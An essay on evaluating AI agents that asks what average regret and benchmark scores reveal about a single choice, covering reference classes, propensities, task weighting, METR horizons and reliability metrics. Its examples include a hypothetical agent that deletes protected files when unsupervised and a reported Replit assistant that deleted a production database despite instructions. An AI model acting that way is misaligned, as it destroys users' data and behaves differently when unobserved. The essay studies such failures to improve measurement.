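# What average performance across many goals shows about what an agent will do

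## The inference from an average score to a particular choice

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. Researchers and companies mostly judge agents by running them on many tasks and averaging the scores. They then use the average to predict how the agent will behave in a particular situation. People rarely spell out this inference, and it can fail at several steps.

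Suppose a firm builds an agent to run office errands, such as filing invoices, booking rooms and clearing space on a shared drive. An evaluator tests it on 1,000 errands, weighted equally. The agent's average normalised regret, the share of the best achievable score that it misses, is 0.02. In ten of the errands, the quickest route is to delete files that the user told the agent to keep. What can the evaluator conclude about those ten?

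An average of 0.02 shows less about a particular choice than it seems to. Ten errands carry one per cent of the weight, so an agent that failed completely on all of them would add only 0.01 to its average and could still finish at 0.02. An agent that never touched a protected file could also finish at 0.02. An evaluator with the full logs can check those ten errands directly. The inference matters when the logs are missing, or when the errand is an eleventh one that nobody has run.

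### The terms, applied to the office agent

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what the agent has seen so far into an action, or into a probability for each available action. A goal is what the evaluator scores in a task, either a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, or a condition to reach. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) build goals from conditions that must hold now, at the next step or eventually, and combine them into sequences and either-or choices. Their example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine by following steps in a fixed order or find an engineer and report the fault. In *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a goal is simply one state from a set, and the episode ends when the agent reaches it.

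The task "clear enough space for tonight's backup" is an "eventually" goal. If whoever writes it doesn't add "and the protected files still exist", a run that deletes those files meets the goal as fully as one that keeps them.

The goal distribution is the set of goals in the average together with their weights, here 1,000 errands weighted at one thousandth each. The return is the total reward the agent collects in a task, usually with later rewards discounted. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the standard set-up, in which the reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a number such as 0.99, and the results are added up. The agent's overall score is the expected return over goals and starting states. If clearing the drive earns a reward of 1 on completion, and takes 10 steps by deletion or 20 by careful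 archiving, the returns are about 0.904 and 0.818. Discounting therefore favours deletion, even though the reward for completion is the same for both methods.

Normalised regret compares what the agent achieved with the best that any policy could have achieved. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, defines it as

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{V}{V^*},$$

where $V$ is the agent's probability of success and $V^*$ the highest attainable one, which has to be above zero. An agent that succeeds with probability 0.882 where 0.9 was possible has a regret of 0.02. The formula works for non-negative returns too, and on the drive-clearing errand it gives an awkward result. The deleting agent has a regret of 0, while the careful one has a regret of about 0.096, so following the user's instruction costs it nearly a tenth of its score. If the evaluator had made the survival of the files part of the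 success condition, the deletion would have counted as complete failure, with a regret of 1.

Average regret is the mean of these figures over the goal distribution, and worst-case regret is the largest of them. The office agent's regret adds up to 20 across its 1,000 errands. It may have lost 0.02 on every errand, or failed 20 outright and done the rest perfectly. Average regret is 0.02 either way, but worst-case regret is 0.02 in the first pattern and 1 in the second. Richens and colleagues assume a limit on regret for every goal up to a certain complexity, whereas Nayebi assumes a limit only on the average.

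The inference also depends on whether the agent knows its goal. A goal-conditioned agent is told its goal and can act differently for each one, while a goal-blind agent is not told. When a goal-blind agent encounters a full drive, it can't tell whether its errand is to protect the old files or remove them, so its policy there has to be a compromise over the whole mix of goals. The office agent reads its instructions, so it is goal-conditioned. This helps its average score, but it also makes its behavior on one errand weaker evidence of its behavior on another, because a policy that takes the goal as an input can be careful under 990 instructions and careless under ten.

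### Three conclusions from one number

A score of 0.02 best supports a forecast about frequency. If the evaluator drew the errands at random from the office's work, and neither the work nor the agent changes, the agent will miss about 2 per cent on the next batch too. If every shortfall was an outright failure, the test found 20 failures in 1,000 errands, with a standard error of roughly 0.4 percentage points, which is good enough for planning. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) severely criticise average scores in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, but they accept that such scores can support this kind of forecast. Their example is a language model that scores 62.5% on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems. They write that if the problems were a representative sample, the score would converge on the share of correct answers to expect from further samples of the same kind.

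People also use the score to predict a particular case described in advance. Suppose the drive will be full on Friday, and the files taking up the space will be signed contracts that the user wants kept. Someone who says "the agent is 98 per cent reliable, so there is a 2 per cent chance that we lose the contracts" is wrongly treating Friday's errand as a random draw from the 1,000. They already know the facts about it that make deletion the quick route.

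People explain an agent's good performance by saying that it is competent, is careful, or respects instructions. These words describe a disposition, a stable property that consists in what the agent would do under given conditions, including conditions that never came up in the test. An evaluator could be right about how often the agent does well and still be wrong about its disposition. For example, an agent that spares files only because it has not yet faced a tight deadline may have the same record as one that would spare them under any deadline.

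### Why a frequency does not settle a single case

Philosophers of probability call the trouble with Friday's errand the reference class problem, which John Venn discussed in the nineteenth century and Hans Reichenbach in the twentieth. On the frequency view, the probability of an attribute is the rate at which it occurs in some class of cases. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Interpretations of Probability*, Alan Hájek applies this view to his own probability of living to 80. He belongs to the class of males, the class of non-smokers, and the class of philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname. The share who reach 80 presumably differs from class to class, so he has one probability as a male and another as a non-smoker, and the frequencies alone do not single out either as his own. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, accepted that "probability of death"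 has no meaning when applied to one person. Giving up the frequency view may not help, since Hájek notes that the other interpretations face analogous problems.

Reichenbach's advice was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That works when the classes nest neatly inside one another. Often they only overlap, as in a puzzle that Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, take from the philosophical literature. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Ten of those present are Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 are Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian Boy Scout, the only one there. The chance that he failed to pay is 99 per cent going by the crowd, 10 per cent going by the scouts and 33 per cent going by the Canadians, and there are no statistics on Canadian scouts. (Taken literally, the counts give Alfred away. Nine scouts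 and two Canadians make eleven payers, only ten people paid, so somebody counts twice, and it has to be him. With eleven payers in the crowd the puzzle is back.)

Friday's errand is in the same position as Alfred. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 errands involve a full drive, with an average regret of 0.10, and 400 come with an instruction to leave something alone, with an average regret of 0.025. The ten risky errands belong to both groups. An evaluator could quote 0.02, 0.025 or 0.10 for Friday's errand, and each would be a correct average over a class that contains errands like it. All three figures are compatible with perfect conduct on the ten risky errands and with complete failure on every one.

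Narrowing the class to just the ten errands removes the conflict, but it also discards nearly all of the data. The evaluator might find no deletions in the ten logs, but an agent that deletes protected files on a quarter of such errands would still get through ten without a deletion about one time in eighteen.

Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when someone has to make many predictions instead of one. Two statistical models can both match the observed frequencies in every class that anyone has thought to check, yet assign clearly different probabilities to a sizeable share of cases. The cases where the first model's probability is clearly higher form one reference class, and those where it is clearly lower form another. In the larger of these classes, the models' average predictions are so far apart that the observed frequency must differ substantially from at least one of them.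 Correcting the faulty model lowers its squared error. Because that error cannot fall below zero, the correction can be repeated only a limited number of times before the two models nearly agree on almost all cases. In Roth and Tolbert's illustration, some 34,000 data points bring two fairly good models to within 0.05 of each other on 95 per cent of cases.

This answer works for a hospital that predicts thousands of readmissions, but it helps the office much less. The ten errands are one per cent of the work, well within the 5 per cent on which the models may still differ, so one model could put the chance of deletion on them near zero and the other near one. By the same formula, tightening the tolerance to 0.01 would require about 9.5 million errands, and the guarantee would still leave out one per cent of cases. Roth and Tolbert acknowledge that the problem remains for individual predictions.

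### Dispositions, capabilities and propensities

A person who chooses a reference class sensibly already relies on some idea of which features of a case affect the outcome, and that idea is about dispositions rather than frequencies. To estimate how long a professor will live, for example, they would consider whether the professor smokes, because smoking affects the body, but would ignore the vowels in the professor's surname.

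Fragility is the usual example of a disposition. A wine glass in a cupboard is fragile, even if it never breaks, because it would probably break if something struck it hard enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing about an object's actual behaviour seems necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. Philosophers call the blow the stimulus condition and the breaking the manifestation. On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck.

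Two counterexamples to that analysis also apply to the office example. A glass wrapped in packing material would survive the blow, but most people would still call it fragile; the packing masks its disposition to break. A styrofoam dish is not disposed to break when struck, but it mimics fragility if a man who hates the sound of struck styrofoam is nearby and would tear it apart on hearing it. Similarly, if the test environment silently blocks every delete command, the files survive however often the agent tries to remove them. If a faulty synchronisation tool erases whatever the agent moves, files vanish even though the agent has no tendency to delete anything. Some philosophers reply that the packed glass has lost its disposition to break when struck and keeps only a disposition to break when struck without packing. For an evaluator, the dispute comes down to specifying which object is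 being tested. Voudouris and colleagues likewise argue that a bare language model and the product with its filters are different systems, like a glass and a glass in a protective box.

More broadly, they propose treating the capabilities and propensities of AI systems as dispositions in this sense. A disposition is the whole relationship between the context and the probability of a given behaviour, which rises or falls as the context varies and the system stays fixed. It must have a causal basis in the system and the context, it comes in degrees, and it can be used to compare systems that have never faced the same test.

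The two families depend on different parts of the context. Capabilities vary with the demands of the task. For example, the office agent's capability to archive files is reflected in how its success rate falls as the number of files or the depth of the folders grows. Propensities vary with incentives, by which Voudouris and colleagues mean whatever makes a behaviour more or less inviting without making it harder, such as a plausible justification or a sign that somebody is watching. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes the contrast as one between what a system can do and what it tends to do, and adds that comparing a system's capabilities with a task's demands is not enough to predict behaviour. For example, an agent that can archive 5,000 files without losing any may still delete them when nobody is checking.

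On this account, a success rate manifests an agent's dispositions as a count of broken glasses manifests fragility, but the count also depends on how many glasses somebody dropped. Suppose the office agent deletes protected files whenever no supervisor is logged in, and never otherwise. The same agent will rarely delete files in an office where supervisors are logged out for one risky errand in a hundred, but will often do so in an office that runs its errands overnight. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) objects to single propensity scores for this reason, because they shift with the mixture of situations in the benchmark. Agents with different dispositions can also get the same score. One may reach 0.02 by losing its way in long errands and another by deleting files in short ones.

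Voudouris and colleagues illustrate the point with a comic example. Someone with no theory of heat tests a cup of tea with eight improvised indicators, including tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and a couple of hands. Five give a positive result, so the tester concludes that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. The score rises with hotter tea, but it also depends on which indicators were within reach, and it gives no basis for claims about tea at temperatures outside the range they cover.

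The account's proponents admit that there is not yet a mature theory of which features of a context matter for AI systems. Without one, an evaluator who picks out "no supervisor present" as the relevant feature seems to be choosing a reference class again. But this choice can be tested. The evaluator can run the same errand with and without a supervisor and see whether the agent's conduct changes, whereas counting people at the rodeo would not show whether being Canadian had anything to do with paying. Even so, a feature can be both a demand and an incentive. A shorter deadline, for example, makes careful archiving harder and deletion more attractive. If deletions rise as the deadline shrinks, the agent may have run out of time to find the careful route, or it may have found it and taken the quick one anyway.

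## Checking which goals were averaged and how

To judge what an average regret of 0.02 implies for Friday's errand, the evaluator has to know which errands were averaged, how much each one counted, and how the results were put on a common scale. Any of these choices can change which of two agents has the lower average regret.

Suppose an evaluator tests two versions of the office agent on 1,000 errands and counts an errand as a success only if the protected files survive. The careless version deletes the files in all ten risky errands, for a regret of 1 each, and has a regret of about 0.01 on each of the other 990. The careful version has a regret of 0 on the risky errands and about 0.02 on each of the others. Both average about 0.02. If the evaluator leaves out the risky errands, the careless version looks twice as good, with an average regret of 0.010 against 0.020 for the careful version.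 If the evaluator instead counts each risky errand ten times, because a lost contract costs more than a late invoice, the average is 0.10 for the careless version and 0.018 for the careful one.

### Which goals are in the set

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them, and its name can be a poor guide to its contents. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 language-model benchmarks with about 839,000 questions, labelled by subject, skill and cultural focus. Among the English questions, 65.1 per cent fall outside the subjects that their own benchmark advertises. More than half of MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, is humanities and social science, while 76.1 per cent of its Korean counterpart is science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model that does worse on the Korean test may be worse at Korean, or it may just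 be worse at engineering. (A language model assigned the subject labels, with 87 per cent accuracy on a validation set, so these shares are approximate.)

Averages can also include broken tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a test of agents on simulated customer-service requests. They kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. All the agents were significantly more accurate on the clean tasks. Their reported confidence also matched their results better, because an agent that is highly confident in a correct solution looks overconfident when the solution is marked wrong due to a faulty answer key.

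### How much each goal counts

Weighting every errand equally is also a choice. If 300 of the 1,000 errands are near-copies of one invoice task, performance on that task determines 30 per cent of the score.

The most ambitious attempt to set weights on principle is by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define an agent's intelligence as its average performance over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

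$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\mu$ is an environment, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward there, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. This weighting follows Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses, and keeps the sum over infinitely many environments finite. No algorithm can compute $K$ in general, so in practice people can only approximate the measure.

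The length of a program depends on the reference machine that runs it. Suppose one agent has an expected score of 0.9 in a maze and 0.2 in a card game, and another has the reverse. On a machine that describes the maze in 3 bits and the card game in 6, the weights are 1/8 and 1/64, so the maze specialist has a weighted total of 0.116 and the card player 0.039. On a machine that swaps the two lengths, the card player leads by the same amount.

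Switching machines changes any $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. For many purposes this hardly matters, because the constant becomes negligible for long enough data. But the intelligence measure uses $K$ in an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits can multiply a weight by a million. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself construct reference machines that put nearly all the weight on an environment that rewards an agent for following one particular policy and punishes it for departing from that policy. On a suitable machine, any computable policy, however foolish, scores close to the maximum. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, maximises the measure on the machine used to define it, but can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

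It would be circular to reply that these machines are contrived and that an honest evaluator would pick a simple one. "Simple" again means having a short description, and the length of a description depends on the reference machine.

An office can choose weights more easily than Legg and Hutter could, because it knows what it will use the average for. Weighting errands by how often they come up gives the expected regret on a random errand, while weighting them by how much damage a failure would do gives something closer to expected damage. Both averages are reasonable, but they can be far apart, as the two versions of the office agent show.

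### Putting different scores on one scale

Normalised regret makes errands comparable by dividing each score by the best achievable one. Often nobody knows the best achievable score, so researchers use some other yardstick. The standard example comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. Researchers train agents on 57 old Atari video games, whose points run from tens in some games to hundreds of thousands in others. To combine them, they usually compute a human-normalised score:

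$$\frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random player's score}}{\text{human tester's score} - \text{random player's score}}.$$

A normalised score is 0 for random play and 1 for the human tester, with no upper limit. Suppose random play earns 100 points in one game and the human earns 130, while the agent finds a trick that earns 1,600. The agent's normalised score is 1,500 divided by 30, or 50. In another game, random play earns nothing, the human earns 10,000 and the agent earns 9,000, for a normalised score of 0.9. The first result counts for more than fifty times as much as the second in the average, mostly because the human tester beat random play by only 30 points in the first game.

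The table shows three invented agents on eight games, with the scores of each in ascending order.

| Agent | Human-normalised scores | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 50 | 7.00 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.1 |
| B | 2.0 in every game | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.9 |

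If the scores are for the same games in the same order, B beats A in seven of the eight, yet A's mean is more than three times as high. The median corrects this, but it depends only on the middle of the list. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommended it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), partly because the median is statistically inefficient when each game has only a few training runs. But A and C tie on both the median and the interquartile mean, even though A can hardly play two of the games. A low percentile would reveal those two games, but it doesn't reflect any of the higher scores and can vary widely when it is calculated from only a handful of scores.

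This has happened with real agents. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first agent to beat the human tester in all 57 games. DeepMind's earlier agent, MuZero, had a higher mean and median score but fell short of the human tester in several games.

Following the usual advice to distrust the mean would hide the careless office agent's ten deletions. The median, interquartile mean and 95th percentile of its regret are all 0.01, because the deletions are only the worst one per cent. These robust statistics leave out the cases the user cares about, and of the summaries so far, only the mean and the worst case reflect the deletions. Regret can't exceed 1, so no single errand can dominate the mean as the trick game does.

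Builders of generalist agents, which handle many kinds of task with one system, have tried other summaries. DeepMind's XLand project (2021) trained agents in a huge family of generated 3D games. Nobody knew the highest possible reward in each game, so the team normalised scores by how well its own trained agents could play and reported several percentiles instead of one mean. Gato (2022), a single network also from DeepMind, covered 604 tasks, from Atari to stacking blocks with a robot arm. Its headline result was that it exceeded half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them. This kind of count treats a task at 51 per cent of expert level the same as one at 100 per cent, and a near miss the same as a total failure.

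Results for more recent agents are mostly success rates. SIMA 2 (2025), a Google DeepMind agent that follows instructions in 3D video games, has separate rates for games that were absent from its training. The headline figure for NitroGen (2026), a game-playing model from Nvidia and its collaborators, is an improvement of "up to 52%" in task success on unseen games over models trained from scratch. That is the best case in a range, not an average. The robotics company Physical Intelligence gave its household-robot model π0.5 (2025) partial credit for the steps it completed. Partial credit is useful when few attempts succeed outright, but it can give different records the same score. A robot scores 80 per cent over ten days if it puts away eight of ten dishes every day, or if it puts away all ten on eight days and none on the other two.

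How a study scores its tasks can change how general an ability seems. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict one column of a data table from the others, on 316 tasks drawn from 31 datasets. They scored each task by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For GPT-4o mini, the dataset explained only 19 per cent of the variation in scores, so good results on some columns of a table were weak evidence of a good result on another. When they divided each score by that of a conventional method trained on labelled data, as a stand-in for the best achievable score, the dataset's share rose to 53 per cent. Much of the original variation came from some columns being harder to predict than others. The raw score is more useful for deciding whether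 to rely on a prediction, and the normalised score for judging whether the model knows the subject.

### A task length completed half the time

The most widely quoted aggregate for AI agents is the time horizon, published by the research nonprofit METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) defined the 50 per cent horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate, and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's latest evidence on public models, whose capabilities had become harder to measure.

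To get a horizon under METR's original method, skilled people attempt each task against the clock, and the agent attempts it several times. Analysts then fit a curve for the agent's chance of success $p$ on tasks that take people a time $t$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

The horizon, the time at which $p$ equals one half, is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. Although it is measured in hours, it depends on the same three choices as any other average.

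METR's common scale is the time a task takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's earlier data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A system whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both look like a factor of ten on METR's chart. The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variant, so the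 trend is more certain than any one model's horizon.

METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families of related tasks. A family of 16 tasks would have 16 times the influence of a one-task family if every task counted equally, and the same influence if every family counted equally. METR compromises by dividing each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, which gives the family of 16 four times the influence. Nguyen and Fithian tested their models under all three schemes and describe the choice as one about which prediction problems to average over.

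The selection of tasks probably matters most. One of the original paper's main authors reported in a January 2026 note on the measure's limits that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software (METR, 2026). METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes a benchmark from its main analysis when, for more than half of the models, the time tasks take people is too weakly related to the model's success for a horizon to mean much. This is sensible, but it limits what the remaining horizons can show about work in general. The November 2026 report added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results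 are compatible with continued gains on checkable tasks.

The phrase "half the time" is ambiguous too. A model with a two-hour horizon might reliably complete half of all two-hour tasks, or it might have an even chance on each of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had had an even chance on every task, only about 3 per cent of tasks would have come out the same way all six times, compared with the about two-thirds that did.

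The office also learns little from a 50 per cent horizon about the reliability it needs. According to the January note, some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98 per cent or more. To measure a 99 per cent horizon, METR would need roughly 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with errors in well under one per cent of them. If the tasks were not diverse enough, the tests could miss the type of task that the agent fails in actual use.

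### Sorting the tasks into groups

To find out which half of the tasks an agent passes, an evaluator can sort them into groups and score each group separately. BenchHub did this with 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on about 33,000 English questions. It compared pairs of models whose overall accuracies were within 5 percentage points of each other. The median difference was only 1.24 points overall, but 4.70 points when the models were compared subject by subject, 5.02 skill by skill and 4.49 by level of cultural specificity. In the most extreme pair, the average difference across subjects was 8.46 points. In 29.5 per cent of all pairs, the model that did better on science did worse on art and sports.

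Some of this is noise. Differences within categories don't cancel out when one model leads in some categories and the other leads in the rest, so even two identical models would show a gap by chance, and the gap would be larger with fewer questions per category. Noise matters less to someone choosing a model for a particular job, because they can test the relevant category with more questions.

A long table of category scores is hard to compare across benchmarks. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) reduce it to one number, HARMONY, that measures how evenly a model's performance is spread over a benchmark. They group questions on which the model's predicted answers are similar. Each group's weight is its share of the questions multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the model's accuracy on the group moves away from its overall average. They rescale the weights to add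 up to 1 and compute their entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is divided. The result lies between 0 and 1. A high value means that the model's accuracy is close to its average on many sizeable groups, so the average describes its performance on them well.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed this for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models from five families. They then removed some near-duplicate questions, taking out more where HARMONY was low. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. On PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research, it changed substantially, often by a statistically significant amount. A developer comparing models for medical use could therefore get a different result by removing repetitive questions.

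HARMONY is hard to interpret when one group of goals is very small, as with the office agent, whose errands divide into 990 ordinary ones and ten risky ones. If the agent does equally well on both groups, HARMONY is about 0.08, because one group holds nearly all the errands. If it does perfectly on the ordinary errands and fails all ten risky ones, HARMONY is about 0.02. Both values are very low, so a reader who sees only the score can't tell whether the agent fails the risky errands or the test just contains few of them. Uzunoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that either cause can lower the score. The evaluator is better off reporting the result for such a small group separately.

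### Running the same task again

The result for a single task can also be an average over several attempts. Language models choose words partly at random, and small numerical differences between runs can lead an agent to act differently. Suppose two agents score 50 per cent, but one always passes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, while the other passes every task half the time. Someone using the first agent can learn which tasks to give it, but gains nothing from retrying. Retrying often works with the second agent, as long as someone can recognise a good result and a bad one does no lasting harm.

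Rabanser and colleagues separate the two with a measure of outcome consistency. A task on which the agent succeeds in a share $p$ of its runs scores $1 - 4p(1-p)$, and the measure is the average score over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time, so the first agent gets 1 and the second gets 0. With five runs per task, the second agent's measured success rate can't be exactly one half, and its expected score is 0.2. GPT-5 would get about 0.67 on tasks near its horizon if it had an even chance of success on every task in the third where its results were mixed. An agent that fails every task every time also gets 1, so the measure is only useful alongside a success rate.

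The consistency measure also becomes less informative as success rates rise. An agent that succeeds 98 per cent of the time overall must have a consistency of at least 0.92, even if its failures are completely random, so the office agent would look consistent whatever the pattern of its failures.

Another measure, pass^k, is more sensitive here. It is the chance that an agent succeeds on a task in all $k$ attempts, averaged over tasks. The 2024 paper "τ-bench" introduced it as a stricter counterpart to pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. With five attempts, the agent that always passes the same half of the tasks scores 50 per cent on both measures. The coin-tossing agent scores 97 per cent on pass@5 and 3 per cent on pass^5. If an agent has succeeded in $c$ of $n$ runs on a task, the standard estimate of pass^k for that task is the share of possible sets of $k$ runs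 that contain only successes. For example, four successes in five runs give a pass^3 of 0.4, because four of the ten possible sets of three leave out the failure.

An average success rate limits the possible values of pass^k but doesn't determine it. Suppose the office agent repeats each errand weekly for 50 weeks, with an average success rate of 98 per cent. If every errand has the same 2 per cent risk of failure each week, 36 per cent of errands will succeed in all 50 weeks. If the agent always fails the same 2 per cent of errands, 98 per cent will succeed in all 50 weeks. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) recommend this kind of all-of-$k$ reporting in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* because average accuracy doesn't show how likely a system is to perform correctly over repeated use.

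Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 clean τ-bench tasks and 165 from GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves web browsing and handling files. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the model's temperature, which controls random word choice, set to zero where possible. They also ran the tasks with five rewordings of each instruction, with tool faults injected at a rate of 20 per cent, and with changed data formats and tool names.

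Outcome consistency was low across all the models, including the newest. Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved a little on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task and doesn't always pick the same one. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Most handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many had trouble when the instruction was reworded.

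METR's data seem to show the opposite. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if repeated runs were independent, with chances of success set by the standard fitted curve, about 60 per cent of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83 per cent. On those software tasks, then, much of what looks like chance in an agent's average is a fixed difference between tasks of the same length. The two findings can both be true because the tasks differ, and METR's data include many that were far too easy or far too hard for the agent, where repeated runs would be expected to agree. A consistency figure from one set of tasks may therefore not hold for another.

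Rabanser and colleagues also score safety. They multiply the rate of rule violations by their average severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high, and subtract the result from one. They leave this score out of their overall reliability figure because, they argue, averaging would hide rare disasters. If the office agent destroyed ten sets of contracts in 1,000 errands, its safety score would be 0.99, the same as if it had committed 40 low-severity violations. Their paper opens with a real case much like this invented one, in which the software company Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

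For Friday's errand, the evaluator can let the agent try the errand five times on a copy of the drive. Five clean runs are good evidence that a sixth would be clean if the agent's runs on the same task nearly always agree. Otherwise, they could well be luck. Because many agents make mistakes when an instruction is reworded, the evaluator may learn more by phrasing this one five different ways than by repeating it word for word.

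## Calculating what an average implies for one choice

Suppose the evaluator has checked the 1,000 errands, accepts their equal weights and trusts the average regret of 0.02. The regrets then add up to 20. If more than 40 errands had a regret of 0.5 or more, their regrets alone would add up to more than 20. At most 40 errands, or 4 per cent, can therefore have a regret that high.

This is a case of Markov's inequality. If a non-negative quantity has an average of $\bar\delta$, it reaches a level $r$ or higher in at most $\bar\delta/r$ of cases. An average regret of 0.02 therefore allows complete failure (a regret of 1) on at most 2 per cent of errands, and a regret of 0.1 or more on at most 20 per cent. Tightening these limits requires knowing more about the agent, because some agents reach them. For example, an agent with a regret of exactly 0.5 on 40 of 1,000 errands and 0 on the rest reaches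 the 4 per cent limit for a regret of 0.5 or more.

The 4 per cent applies to a random case, meaning an errand drawn from the tested distribution, but Friday's errand is a named case, meaning one picked out in advance by its description. An errand with weight $p$ adds $p$ times its regret to the average, and the other errands add at least zero, so its regret can't exceed $\bar\delta/p$. With a weight of 1/1,000, that limit is 20. Regret never exceeds 1, so the average puts no further limit on this errand. It could rule out complete failure only if the errand carried more than 2 per cent of the weight, or if the average were below 0.001. For the ten risky errands together, the limit on average regret is 2, which is still above the maximum possible.

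### From regret to the probability of the worse action

Regret measures how much score the agent lost, but the evaluator wants to know what it chose. Nayebi connects the two for a decision between two actions. Let the better action succeed with probability $u_+$ and the worse one with probability $u_-$, and let $w$ be the probability that the agent takes the worse one. Its chance of success is $(1-w)u_+ + w u_-$, and the best possible chance is $u_+$. Putting these into the definition of normalised regret gives

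$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{u_+ - u_-}{u_+}.$$

The difference $u_+ - u_-$ is the margin, and dividing it by $u_+$ gives the relative margin. Regret is the probability of the worse action times the relative margin.

Suppose the agent has a regret of 0.02 on a choice between looking up where an invoice belongs, which succeeds with probability 0.9, and guessing, which succeeds with probability 0.6. The relative margin is one third, so the agent guesses 6 per cent of the time. If guessing succeeded with probability 0.88, the relative margin would be 0.022, and an agent with the same regret would guess 90 per cent of the time. If guessing succeeded with probability 0.882 or more, the agent could guess every time and keep its regret within 0.02.

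An agent that always acts the same way in the same situation has a $w$ of either 0 or 1. With chances of 0.9 and 0.6, its regret is either 0 or one third, so if its regret is below one third, it looked the answer up.

An average over many choices gives a weaker result, because some of them may have small margins. Suppose a share $q$ of the choices have a relative margin of at least $c$. Each of these choices has a regret of at least $c$ times the agent's probability of taking the worse action, and the remaining choices have a regret of at least zero. Averaging over everything gives $\bar\delta \ge q\,c\,\bar w$, or

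$$\bar w \le \frac{\bar\delta}{q\,c},$$

where $\bar w$ is the average probability of the worse action among the large-margin choices. Nayebi proves this for bets in which one action succeeds exactly when the other fails, but the same steps work for any choice between two actions. The table shows the highest value of $\bar w$ that an average regret of 0.02 allows.

| Share of choices with at least this margin | Relative margin 1 | Relative margin 1/3 | Relative margin 0.022 |
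|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 6% | 90% |
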